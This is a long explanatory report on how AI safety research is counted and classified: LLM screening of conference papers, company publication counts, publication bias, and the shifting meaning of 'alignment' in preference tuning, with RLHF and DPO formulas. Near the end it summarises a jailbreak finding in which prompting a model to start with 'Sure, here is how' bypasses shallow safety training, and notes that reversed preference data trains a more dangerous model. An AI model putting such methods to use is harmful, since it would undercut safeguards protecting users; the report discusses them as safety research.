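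The check didn't include ICLR, where Gemini rejected only 11 of 613 papers, compared with 932 of 1,970 at NeurIPS. The two conferences publish similar research, so the difference probably comes from something in the selection process.

Silva and Oduro had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash screen every abstract, with instructions to keep a paper when unsure. A later version of the model judged the kept papers in more detail. As their main check, they gave samples to Gemma 4, an open model from Google. The models agreed on whether to keep a paper in 98% of cases (kappa 0.89). They agreed less often on whether safety or ethics was a real goal of a paper or a side note (85%, kappa 0.46).

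One of the two researchers then read the papers on which the models disagreed. In 18 of 30 disagreements over screening, the researcher agreed with Gemma, each time because DeepSeek had kept a paper that didn't belong. In 29 of 34 disagreements over a paper's goal, the researcher agreed with DeepSeek. So the screening let in too many papers, as intended, and the second step seems to have removed a good part of the excess. But nobody read the papers on which the models agreed, so this check couldn't find any mistakes that both models made.

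Language models have done less well at sorting papers by general subject, though the models tested are old. In *On the Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Automating Categorization*, Shahi and Hummel (2025) had four open models assign papers to top-level fields such as engineering or the life sciences. The best of them, Llama 3.1, was right 82% of the time. In *Automating Categorization of Scientific Texts with In-Context Learning and Prompt-Chaining*, Shahi and Hummel (2026) split the task into steps, with a model choosing a field, then a subject within it, then a topic within that. The best model reached 90% for fields and 80.5% for subjects, but only about 50% for topics. Artificial intelligence is one of the topics in their scheme, and AI safety would be a level below it.

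The 50% is not an estimate of the tracker's accuracy, because all four models date from mid-2024 and today's are far better. The task was also harder in some ways, since the model had to match a single label chosen by someone else, and one label combined six water-related subjects.

Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, can greatly affect accuracy. When Shahi and Hummel raised it from 0.2 to 0.8, Llama's accuracy rose from 34% to 82%, but at 1.0 it fell to 72%. Silva and Oduro ran their models at 1.0, so a borderline abstract could get a different label on a second run. Anyone with the tracker's code could classify the same papers several times and report how many change class.

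### What conference abstracts leave out

A model given only the abstract can miss a safety experiment in the body of a paper, or classify a paper as safety research because of a claim that the experiments don't support. The tracker's stated limitations also include the fuzzy border between safety and the neighbouring classes, and the absence of workshop papers, preprints and blog posts. It is presented as a measure of how far safety has entered mainstream AI research, with a warning against treating it as a study of the whole field.

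Another public database gives some idea of how much safety research is published outside the conferences. Its builder started with about 350 known safety papers, collected some 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and had Anthropic's Claude read the ones it confidently judged to be about safety. The database now has nearly 4,000 papers published since 2020, mostly from a preprint server, compared with the tracker's 1,320 from 2020 to 2025. Different criteria must explain some of the gap. The database also underrepresents blog posts and other work that academic papers rarely cite.

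The tracker also doesn't measure how much a paper matters for extinction risk. Its creators wanted to add such a score, but they found that language models judge this poorly and that people sometimes disagree. In an informal test, Gemini 3.1 Pro classified each of ten papers from the MATS fellowship as aiming to reduce existential risk, usually citing what the researchers had written about future systems. The answers may well be correct, but because they were all the same, they can't separate important papers from marginal ones.

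### Papers without a safety organisation behind them

To find out who was behind the safety papers, the tracker's creators also drew up a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and searched for these names on each paper's first page and in its acknowledgements. A language model then classified each match as an author's affiliation, an acknowledgement or a passing mention, and picked the organisation that had probably led the work.

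A company is credited with leading a paper only if its own researchers led it, but a fellowship is credited even if it appears only in the acknowledgements. MATS comes first with 48 papers, followed by Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. The creators say they were too lenient with organisations that aren't companies, which raised Mila's count. If the count instead includes every paper with at least one affiliated author, Google DeepMind leads with 107. Among funders, Open Philanthropy appears in 120 papers and the next largest philanthropic funder in only 10.

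About 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers with an available full text had a link to a listed organisation or funder. The share fell from 5 of 9 papers in 2019 to 150 of 954 (16%) in 2026. Nine papers are a poor baseline, but about a third of the papers from all years before 2026 had a link (about 450 of some 1,350), roughly double the 2026 share.

The creators estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations, far too few to explain this. An outdated list could explain more. For example, Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, so a search for the old name alone would miss later acknowledgements. A list without new organisations would have the same effect.

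If the fall is real, researchers outside the listed organisations wrote most of the additional papers. They may have started working on safety problems, or they may have started describing their existing research as safety. The available evidence fits either explanation. In Roytburg and Miller's data, only 13% of the 9,634 authors with purely safety-related work had more than one paper, and a single paper could come from a newcomer who intends to stay in the field or from someone who used its terms once.

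Silva and Oduro found that safety became a more central goal of the papers as the number of papers grew. That counts against the idea that researchers merely added a sentence about safety to unrelated work. But their model judged how central safety was from the abstract, which is the first thing a researcher would rewrite to present old work as safety research.

Some researchers could also have entered the count without much changing their interests or vocabulary. Under Silva and Oduro's rules, attacking image classifiers in 2020 was reliability work, while attacking chatbots with similar methods in 2025 is safety work. This may have happened often, since work on attacking, testing and constraining models rose from 18% of the safety papers they counted in 2020 to 60% in 2025. The new papers study a different kind of system with different dangers, so the change is more than relabelling, but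 it could have happened without anyone becoming more worried about AI.

The most direct way to tell these explanations apart would be to take a sample of 2026 safety papers without a link to a listed organisation and have people compare them with papers the same researchers wrote before 2022. If the problems and methods are the same and only the introductions differ, the safety label has spread to work the researchers were already doing. If they used to work on something like image compression and now study deception, they have taken up safety.

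An easier test would be to remove words such as "safety" and "alignment" from the abstracts, or show the model only the methods and experiments, and classify the papers again. If the safety label has spread to other kinds of work, papers by outsiders should drop out of the safety class much more often than papers from safety organisations. The tracker's creators also suggest checking whether researchers at safety organisations cite the outside work. Frequent citations would show that they find the work useful, whatever its original purpose.

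The creators conclude that people who want to help the field should focus on improving the quality and relevance of research by those already interested in safety, not only on adding papers and researchers. That advice makes most sense if the outsiders have actually started working on safety. If many of them are only describing their usual work in safety terms, the field could still be short of researchers despite the 999 papers.

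## Counting the safety papers of AI companies

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have authors on at most a tenth of the safety papers at the three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019, but much of their research never appears at a conference. Three studies have counted their output more directly.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 papers on safe AI development by three companies. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found 1,178 safety and reliability papers among 9,439 papers on generative AI by five companies and six American universities. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Lennart Finke, January 2026) estimated how the safety share of each company's published output had changed over the years. The data in the first two studies end in July 2024 and March 2025,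 so their totals are out of date, but anyone counting today faces the same choices about what to count.

| | Delaney and colleagues | Strauss and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | The same, Meta and Microsoft | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| Period | January 2022 to July 2024 | January 2020 to March 2025 | Up to 2025, from 2016, 2021 or 2023 |
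| Counts as safety | Technical work against large-scale misuse and accidents | Work that finds or reduces harm or makes models more reliable | "Safety", as opposed to "capabilities" or "other" |
| Classifier | People, with a language model as a check | Keywords, then a language model | A language model that sees only titles |
| Credit | First author, or a link on the company's website | Each institution's share of the authors | The website that lists the item |
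| Denominator | None | All generative AI papers found | Everything else on the same website |
| Result for companies | 80 papers | 383 papers, about 15% | Falling share at Anthropic, rising at OpenAI |

### What counts as a company's safety paper

Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, use something close to the narrow definition. They leave out research on reducing risks from systems already in use, on making models harder to steal, and on strengthening society's defences, for example with AI that improves cybersecurity. They looked through the three companies' websites for links to relevant papers and ran a program that searched the preprint server arXiv for papers with a safety term in the title and a first author from one of the companies. After reading the titles and abstracts, they gave each paper the one category that fit it best.

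| Category | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous abilities) | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% |
| Control | 0 | 0% |

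The largest category ranges from RLHF, which companies already used in their products, to speculative methods such as debate, in which two copies of a model argue in front of a human judge. A company has obvious commercial reasons to work on RLHF and few to work on debate, so we can't tell from the 39% figure how much of the research the companies would have done anyway.

The first version of the study had only 61 papers because an error in the code dropped relevant papers from the arXiv search. The correction in September 2024 raised the total by 31%. In the text, Anthropic has 12 of "17" interpretability papers, but the corrected total is 19, so the 17 seems to date from before the correction.

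The corrected list was still incomplete. In a reply to *IAPS* (Stein-Perlman, 2024), a forum post that shared the study, Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind's interpretability team said he thought the dataset missed about half of the company's interpretability work. He named three papers that clearly belonged and two more that would qualify if the interpretability category were as broad as the human-feedback one, which he thought included nearly any post-training paper that mentioned aligning something. Delaney answered that most of these papers had no search term in their titles and no link from the company's website. He didn't want to add them by hand because that would treat the companies inconsistently.

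That is a reasonable rule for a comparison, but it favours companies with well-organised websites. Adding all five papers would raise the total only from 80 to 85, but it would change Google DeepMind's count much more. If Anthropic had at least 12 of the 19 interpretability papers, the other two companies had at most seven between them, and five more would increase that by at least 70%. Omissions like this can therefore change a ranking of the companies within one category even though they have little effect on the overall total.

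Strauss and colleagues use a broad definition that covers a model's whole life, including its use in products, and they count policy research as well as technical work. They started with papers in OpenAlex that had a term such as "GPT", "transformer" or "language model" in the title or abstract. They kept those that also contained at least one word from a second list, which includes "safety" but also "testing", "control" and "evaluation". This removed about half of the papers, and they then used a language model to filter out most of the rest. They variously call this model o3-mini, o4-mini and GPT-4o mini, which are three different models, so anyone repeating the work would first have to find out which one they used for each step.

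The five companies have 383 papers by this count, nearly five times Delaney and colleagues' total. The longer period explains much of the difference, since 383 papers in 63 months is about six a month, compared with 2.6 a month in the earlier study. The rest comes from the two extra companies, the wider definition and the different rules for crediting a paper to a company.

### Is the companies' share 15% or 18%?

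Delaney and colleagues don't say how many papers of other kinds the companies published, so their 80 papers can't be turned into a share. Strauss and colleagues do give the other papers, but in a table that is easy to misread:

| Row label | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Safety & Reliability | 383 | 795 |
| All Generative AI | 2,157 | 6,104 |

Safety papers make up 15.1% of the companies' papers in the dataset (383 of 2,540) and 11.5% of the universities'. The second row, labelled "All Generative AI", must exclude safety papers, because the dataset's total of 9,439 papers is the sum of all four numbers. If that row included them, the total would be only 8,261. Taking the label literally would give shares of 17.8% for the companies (383 of 2,157) and 13.0% for the universities.

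A second table in the paper, which divides the credit for shared papers, confirms this. It lists 255 safety papers and 1,272 others for the companies, which add up to 1,527, exactly the total that Strauss and colleagues give elsewhere for all the companies' generative AI research. Safety papers therefore make up 16.7% of the companies' research and 12.2% of the universities'. A footnote gives 16% and 12%, which matches apart from the rounding. The companies' share is therefore 15% when shared papers are counted whole and about 17% when the credit is divided. The 18% figure comes only from the misleading label.

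Readers can learn little about Anthropic or OpenAI even from the correct figure, because after credit is divided, Google DeepMind has 969 of the companies' 1,527 papers (63%), while OpenAI has 64 and Anthropic 62. Strauss and colleagues also count all of Google's research under the name Google DeepMind, whereas Delaney and colleagues leave out Google Brain, the company's other AI group, until it merged with DeepMind in April 2023. "Google DeepMind" therefore refers to organisations of very different sizes in the two studies.

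Strauss and colleagues also compiled the denominators differently for different companies. OpenAlex had no papers from Anthropic and few from OpenAI, so they collected research from those two companies' websites and counted all of it as generative AI. They counted papers by Meta, Microsoft and Google only if the papers contained one of the search terms.

### Who gets credit for a shared paper

Many AI papers have authors from several institutions. Suppose a company employee is the first author of a paper with nine university co-authors, and a student is the first author of another with nine co-authors from the company. The usual counting rules give the company very different credit:

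| Rule | Employee first, nine from universities | Student first, nine from the company |
|---|---|---|
| Any author from the company | 1 | 1 |
| First author only | 1 | 0 |
| Fractional authorship | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The first-author rule works well when the first author did most of the work and the others advised, but badly when a university student wrote the paper with a company team using the company's models. Delaney and colleagues would count such a paper only if the company's website linked to it. Fractional authorship credits a company according to its share of the authors. In Strauss and colleagues' example, a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four gives OpenAI half a paper and half the citations. This method weights all authors equally, so a colleague who commented on a draft counts as much as the person who ran the experiments.

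They also assigned each author with two employers to just one, choosing one of the eleven institutions in the study wherever possible. A Google researcher who is also a professor in Toronto therefore counts entirely toward Google. This makes the credit add up properly but slightly inflates the total for every institution on the list.

Counting by fractional authorship reduced the companies' safety paper count by a third, from 383 to 255, and their count of other papers by 41%, so the safety share rose from 15% to 17%. Company staff evidently make up a larger share of authors on safety papers than on other papers. Material from the OpenAI and Anthropic websites may explain some of this difference, since a company's own posts tend to list only its own staff as authors.

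Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations to their safety research than any of the six universities, but only Google DeepMind has far more safety papers. Citation totals can depend heavily on a single paper. Strauss and colleagues noticed that their data lacked the roughly 13,000 citations to OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions. OpenAI's total for all its generative AI research was 17,709 without them, so including them would have raised it by nearly three-quarters.

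Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote the forum post about Delaney and colleagues' study, later made his own spreadsheet, partly based on theirs but limited more strictly to catastrophic risks. In *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024*, he admits he mostly ignored collaborations with outside researchers and calls this "pretty bad". He also thought a small company should get more credit than a large one for the same amount of research, but found company size too hard to measure, which is understandable because few companies disclose even the size of their safety teams.

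### How a blog post comes to equal a long paper

All three studies count items of almost any kind equally. A short post about an odd result that took one researcher a week counts as much as a paper that took eight researchers nine months, or about 312 person-weeks. Finke calls this the biggest fault of his analysis. It would be less serious if he had compared the same mix of posts and papers for every company.

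Fractional authorship doesn't solve this problem, because it divides each paper among its authors' institutions, so every paper still counts as one in total, whether it had one author or eighty. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* suggests weighting items by the number of authors or by some other estimate of effort. Weighting by authors would count the eight-person paper as eight, which is closer to its real size but still far below 312.

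Letting each company decide what counts as a paper applies one rule to everyone, but a company can then raise its own count by calling more of its posts papers. Delaney and colleagues counted Anthropic's "Circuits Updates", a collection of short research notes, because Anthropic's website linked to it as a paper. Conmy pointed out that his team had published forum posts of a similar standard, which the study left out. Delaney preferred to defer to each company, even if Google DeepMind's standard was higher than Anthropic's.

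Stein-Perlman wanted safety researchers to score each paper so that he could compare the companies on quality as well as quantity. He gave up on this mainly because he expected to have trouble finding people to do it. Reading and judging a technical paper takes hours, and many of the best-qualified judges work for those companies.

One of Stein-Perlman's readers also concluded from the small total that most safety research happens outside the leading companies, since outsiders might have published more papers on unlearning alone than the companies had on everything. Ryan Greenblatt, another reader, agreed that outside research looked competitive with the companies' work but didn't think counting papers was a good way to compare them. His objection seems right, because a company paper based on experiments inside a frontier model may be impossible for anyone else to write, while ten outside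 papers may test small variations of one method.

### What the companies don't publish

A count of publications correctly measures the share of a company's research that is about safety only if the company publishes safety research and other research at the same rate. Leading AI companies have strong reasons to publish more of their safety research. A new way to train a better model is a trade secret, while a paper on interpretability attracts recruits, reassures regulators and reveals little.

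Suppose two companies each run 20 safety projects and 80 projects to improve their language models. Each publishes papers on 12 of the safety projects and 4 of the others. The second company also has a science division that studies subjects such as protein structure and the weather, and it publishes most of that work.

| | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Safety projects | 20, of which 12 published | 20, of which 12 published |
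| Language-model improvements | 80, of which 4 published | 80, of which 4 published |
| Other science | None | 50, of which 40 published |
| Real safety share | 20% | 13% |
| Safety share of publications | 75% | 21% |

The two companies do exactly the same work on language models, but an outsider who reads their websites would think the first cares far more about safety. The second company's 21% is close to safety's 20% share of its language-model work only because two large errors nearly cancel.

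The size of the error follows from a simple formula. If a company has *s* safety projects and *c* others, and publishes them at rates *p* and *q*, then

published safety items ÷ other published items = (*s* ÷ *c*) × (*p* ÷ *q*)

In the first company, *s* ÷ *c* is 20 ÷ 80, or 0.25. It publishes 60% of its safety projects and 5% of the others, so *p* ÷ *q* is 12. The ratio of safety projects to others among those published is therefore 3 to 1, which makes the published safety share 75%. An outsider who knew *p* ÷ *q* could calculate the real share from the published one, but only the company knows how many projects it has not published.

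Even a small difference in publishing rates can affect a comparison between companies and universities. In Strauss and colleagues' data, safety made up 15% of the companies' papers and 11.5% of the universities'. If universities publish safety and other research at the same rate, but companies are about 1.4 times as likely to publish safety research as other research, then safety makes up the same share of the research done at both. The data therefore don't show that companies give safety a higher priority than universities do.

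One reader of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* made both points in the example. Google DeepMind does far more scientific work unrelated to its Gemini models than the other two companies and is free to publish it, which lowers its safety share. And none of the three publishes most of its research on making language models more capable. Finke asked whether removing the unrelated science would be enough. The reader thought not, because the important question is how much of the work on frontier language models is about safety, and outsiders can't see most of that work. In the example, removing the science would give both companies a share of 75%, which would make them comparable but is still nearly four times the real figure.

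Companies also hold back some safety research. Delaney and colleagues list several reasons: a safety method can make a model more capable and so help competitors, publishing it may affect national security, or nobody wants to spend the time writing it up. They expect the share held back to vary by subject. Publishing research on resisting attacks may help attackers, so robustness could be a larger part of the companies' work than its 13% of the papers. Interpretability research is mostly harmless to publish.

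For this reason they also looked at the companies' incentives, asking whether each kind of research would help a company's reputation, satisfy regulators or make its products more useful. They concluded that model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design were likely to stay neglected without outside support. A reader asked why control wasn't on the list, since it had no papers and weak incentives. Less than two years later, OpenAI named "safety oversight & control" among its safety subteams and projects in its answer to the Future of Life Institute. The zero in the table covered only publications up to July 2024, so it is a bad guide to what the companies work on now.

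Publishing rates can also change. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that public AI research declined across several institutions between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, and they cite a newspaper report that the company was holding research back for competitive reasons. If companies cut back on publishing capabilities research first, safety's share of their papers rises even if they do no more safety work.

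### Anthropic's falling share and OpenAI's rising one

Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. He had a Gemini model estimate from each title how likely the item was to be about safety, capabilities or something else, and fitted a curve for each company. He was surprised to find that Anthropic's safety share fell clearly, while OpenAI's rose and Google DeepMind's rose slightly. He concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from its work around 2023, and that someone judging only by recent output might rank it level with OpenAI.

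His readers soon pointed out that Anthropic publishes many of its safety posts only on a separate alignment site, while Finke had collected posts only from its main research page. Leaving out such a site makes the safety share too low and can also create a false trend. Suppose a company publishes ten safety posts and ten others in its first year, all on the main page, for a share of 50%. Two years later it publishes 20 of each but puts half of the safety posts on a new site. Its real share is still 50%, but the share on the main page has dropped to 33%. Finke accepted the criticism and said he would probably need to make a second version.

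Part of the fall could be real but unrelated to how much safety research Anthropic does. Finke suggests that the people who build products such as Claude Code may have had more to announce. New product research increases the total, so the safety share falls even if the safety teams publish as much as before.

The OpenAI trend rests on very little data. Its 59 posts cover ten years, or about six a year, so moving one post into or out of the safety class changes a typical year's share by about 17 percentage points. Finke's 90% confidence intervals for the companies overlap or nearly overlap. They also account only for chance variation between items, and a missing website or a change in what OpenAI publishes could matter more. The safety share of OpenAI's posts would rise if the company did more safety research, but also if it kept more of its other research secret.

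Classifying by title adds further errors. OpenAI's 2022 work on following instructions appeared in two versions, one with a title beginning "Aligning language models" and the other with a title beginning "Training language models". A model given only the title could easily classify the first as safety and the second as capabilities. Finke also rounded the model's probabilities to a yes or no. If the model gave ten titles a 40% chance each of being about safety, about four should be, but rounding counts none. Adding up the unrounded probabilities would have avoided this with no extra work.

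### Grading the research instead of counting it

Finke calls the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* a much better version of what he tried to do. Its July 2026 edition is also the closest thing to an update of the older counts. The index's indicator for technical safety research covers published work relevant to extreme risks. The institute took much of the evidence for this indicator from AI Lab Watch, a website where Stein-Perlman tracked the companies' safety research until September 2025, and added later work and companies he hadn't covered.

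The index's expert reviewers use this evidence to give each company one grade for "existential safety", rather than a total or a share. The grade combines the published research with the company's strategy, its internal monitoring and its support for outside researchers. Each reviewer decides how much weight to give each part. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six companies an F.

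Having reviewers grade companies avoids treating a blog post and a year's work as equals, but it makes the grade hard to trace back to the research. Reviewers also questioned how much the industry relies on interpretability and on monitoring models' written reasoning, because "detection is not prevention". Interpretability made up nearly a quarter of the papers that Delaney and colleagues counted. A company that doubled its interpretability output would move up in any of the three counts, but might still get the same D+ from a reviewer who thinks the work can't prevent a disaster.

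## "Alignment" in the titles of preference-tuning papers

Papers on human feedback made up 39% of the company safety papers that Delaney and colleagues counted. Many such papers call their subject "alignment", which is also safety researchers' word for getting AI to pursue the goals people intend. A count that treats the word as a sign of safety research will therefore include a lot of work on making chatbots more useful. The word's use for human-feedback work developed gradually, and four papers published between 2017 and 2023 show most of the steps.

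### From a goal to a training stage

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) started from a safety problem. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it, but for many tasks, such as scrambling an egg, nobody knows how to write a reward that captures what people want. A system trained on a rough substitute may score well and still do the wrong thing. The paper linked this difficulty to concerns about "misalignment between our values and the objectives of our RL systems".

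"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" had people compare pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and used their choices to learn the reward. With about an hour of human time, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip. Misalignment was one reason for the work, but the method was called learning from preferences.

Researchers began applying the method to language models in 2019. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) defined an aligned AI as one that is "helpful, honest, and harmless" in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They worked at Anthropic and worried about much more powerful systems, but they thought the best preparation was to align current models first. Their definition of helpfulness included answering concisely and asking follow-up questions when a request is unclear, so by their standard, teaching a model to ramble less is progress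 on alignment.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, a project of OpenAI's Alignment team, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 tuned with RLHF. They called the usual training objective of language models "misaligned" because predicting the next word on a web page isn't the same as following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. In this sense, every freshly pretrained model is misaligned, and the remedy is further training. They added that their method fits a model to the preferences of particular people, mostly their own labellers and researchers, and not to human values in general.

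By 2023, when Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues published *Direct Preference Optimization*, aligning a model could mean little more than fitting it to a set of judged pairs of responses. Textbooks and later papers use the word the same way. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) introduces DPO as "an alternative alignment method". *CS-54k* (2025), which trains models to answer questions about research papers, reviews its training methods under the heading "LLM alignment" and notes that earlier alignment work emphasised dialogue and safety.

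| Paper | What should match what | "Alignment" in the title |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | A system's objective and people's values | No |
| Askell and colleagues, 2021 | An assistant's behaviour and three standards | Yes |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | A model's answers and the user's intention | No |
| Rafailov and colleagues, 2023 | A model's answers and a set of preferences | No |

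The older meaning is still in use, so a reader in 2026 may find both meanings in one reference list. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (2023) compares "alignment" to political slogans that people can rally around because nobody has defined them. Few would object to aligned AI in principle, but researchers have no shared definition to put into practice.

### What the training rewards

Preference tuning starts with a prompt *x* and two answers, *A* and *B*, of which a judge prefers *A*. Most methods assume that each answer has a hidden score, or reward, *r*, and that the judge is more likely to prefer the answer with the higher one:

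P(*A* beats *B*) = σ(*r*(*x*, *A*) − *r*(*x*, *B*))

The function σ turns any number *z* into a probability by the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*z*)), where e is about 2.718. If the two rewards are equal, the judge picks *A* half the time. If *A*'s reward is higher by 1, the judge picks it 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, 88% of the time. This is the Bradley–Terry model from 1952, and chess ratings use the same idea. To allow for carelessness, Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time.

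In RLHF, developers first train a reward model to give scores that make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible. They then train the language model to write answers that get high scores, with a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. The training maximises the average, over many prompts and answers, of

*r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* log(*π*(*y* | *x*) ÷ *π*₀(*y* | *x*))

Here *y* is an answer the model writes during training, and *r*(*x*, *y*) is its score from the reward model. *π*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model in training gives that answer, and *π*₀(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the starting model gives it. The logarithm is natural, and *β* is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. If *β* is 0.1 and the trained model has become four times as likely to give an answer, the penalty for that answer is about 0.14. The average of the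 logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Without the penalty, the model can start to produce strange text that is unlike the reward model's training data and wrongly gets high scores, or it can give nearly the same answer every time.

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the reward model. For any given reward, the model that maximises the RLHF objective has a known form:

*π*(*y* | *x*) = *π*₀(*y* | *x*) × e^(*r*(*x*, *y*) ÷ *β*) ÷ *Z*(*x*)

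*Z*(*x*) is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers to *x* add up to 1. Nobody can calculate it in practice, because there are far too many possible answers. But solving the equation for the reward gives

*r*(*x*, *y*) = *β* log(*π*(*y* | *x*) ÷ *π*₀(*y* | *x*)) + *β* log *Z*(*x*)

and the last term is the same for *A* and *B*, since it depends only on the prompt. It disappears when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the DPO loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, for a single pair:

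loss = −log σ(*β* log(*π*(*A* | *x*) ÷ *π*₀(*A* | *x*)) − *β* log(*π*(*B* | *x*) ÷ *π*₀(*B* | *x*)))

At the start the two models are identical, so both inner logarithms are 0 and the loss is 0.693. With *β* at 0.1, if training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.626. Pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly influence each update the most.

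None of these symbols refers to what the answers are about. The same few lines of code can train a model on any of these pairs:

| Subject | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Declines to explain how to make a nerve agent | Gives a recipe |
| Helpfulness | Says when the tax return is due | Describes the history of income tax |
| Style | Three plain sentences | Ten paragraphs of bullet points |
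| Mathematics | A solution that reaches the right number | A solution with a slip in the second step |

Swapping the two columns in the first row would train a model to be more dangerous without changing the formula. So a paper's use of DPO or RLHF isn't enough to determine whether it is safety research. That depends on its data, its tests and its authors' purpose.

Rafailov and colleagues' experiments illustrate the range. They trained one model to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with an automatic sentiment classifier as the judge. They trained another to summarise Reddit posts, where GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for standard RLHF. They trained a third on 170,000 conversations that Anthropic had collected to make assistants helpful and harmless. But they evaluated it by asking GPT-4 which answer was more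 helpful, so the experiment had safety data but no separate safety test.

### Why nobody knows how many titles there are

Nobody seems to have published a year-by-year count of papers with "alignment" in their titles for arXiv, the ACL Anthology (the main archive of research on language processing) or the big machine-learning conferences. The titles are public; ICLR's *Downloads 2025*, for example, lists those from that year's conference. Counting the ones that contain "alignment" would take minutes, but sorting them by what the word means in each would take much longer.

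The nearest published figures come from Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*. They searched 37,260 English abstracts in the ACL Anthology, dated from 2022 to partway through 2025, for words such as "alignment", "value", "moral", "feedback" and "preferences". They found at least two of these words in 1,089 abstracts. They then removed groups of papers on plainly different subjects, such as medical language processing, which left 790. Three people read those titles and abstracts and found that 497 were about alignment. That is 1.3% of the original collection and fewer than half of the 1,089 matches, although the search had required two words to keep out irrelevant papers.

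Of the 497 they kept 281 that dealt with text and with the social side of alignment, meaning how an AI system ought to behave towards people. A program grouped these by the words in their abstracts:

| How the papers frame alignment | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting and combining preferences | 75 | 27% |
| Values, morals and culture | 66 | 23% |
| Bias and fairness | 45 | 16% |
| Safety constraints, such as resisting jailbreaks | 32 | 11% |
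| Personalisation | 25 | 9% |
| Several languages | 21 | 7% |
| Factual accuracy and consistency | 17 | 6% |

The 11% is not the share of these papers that are about safety, because a paper that uses preference tuning to reduce harmful answers could fall in the first row. When the three readers labelled each paper's target by hand, safety was one of the most common labels, but the most common was "underspecified", for abstracts that don't make clear what behaviour the researchers want.

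A yearly count of titles with "alignment" would also need to be divided by the total number of papers. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) reports 2,445 main-track papers at five leading conferences in 2017 and 19,800 in 2025. The number of titles with "alignment" could therefore have grown about eightfold without any increase in their share. Robustness and interpretability are among the study's 20 most prominent topics, but alignment isn't. However, the topics depend on a fixed vocabulary that might have split alignment papers among several labels.

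Many of the titles would have nothing to do with AI's goals. Biologists align DNA or protein sequences to find the parts that correspond. Image–text alignment matches pictures with descriptions, and entity alignment finds records of the same person or place in two databases. *A Survey of Embedding Space Alignment Methods for Language and Knowledge Graphs* (2020) counted papers over time, from 2012 to 2019, by searching three repositories for "embedding alignment". Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent words or other items, and aligning them means making two sets comparable. A graph of those counts would show "alignment" research growing years before preference tuning became common.

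Requiring a second word like "LLM" or "agent" alongside "alignment" helps less than it used to. *When Do Agents Help?* (2026) is about matching passages of ancient texts with their translations, but it has "LLM and Agentic Alignment" in its subtitle and states that "agentic alignment workflows can be built".

Searching titles for "alignment" would also miss much of preference tuning. It would find only one of the four papers that shaped the word's history. The reference list of *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (2025) includes the preference-tuning papers *SimPO*, *Smaug* and *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, none of which has "alignment" in its title. It also includes a preference-tuning paper on filling in missing parts of images, which has "aligning" in its title. Also counting "align", "aligned" and "aligning" would catch that last paper but would bring in more papers on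 matching images and texts.

### Three papers that share the word

ICLR gave one of its three outstanding paper awards in 2025 to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, by Qi, Panda and colleagues. They found that safety training mostly changes the first few words of a model's answer. If an attacker can get the model to begin with something like "Sure, here is how", it often goes on to give the harmful instructions. Their remedy includes training on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal, so that the model learns to recover. The paper counts as safety research under both the narrow and broad definitions.

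*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) compares ways of tuning a model on answers it writes during training, and tests them on summarising text. A better method could make a model safer if someone applied it to safety data, but better summaries don't show that it would.

The third paper is *PiKa*, from October 2025, whose title describes it as a dataset for "post-training alignment from scratch". According to its summary on OpenTrain AI, a website that lists AI papers, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on a small set of machine-written examples outperformed Meta's own instruction-tuned version, which was trained on more than 10 million examples. The models were tested on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, which use a language model to compare two systems' answers and calculate a win rate.

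| Paper | Main aim | Training data | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Safety Alignment* | Refusals that are harder to break | Harmful requests, with answers that recover | How often attacks succeed |
| *Human Alignment* | A better way to fit preferences | Preferences between summaries | Quality of summaries |
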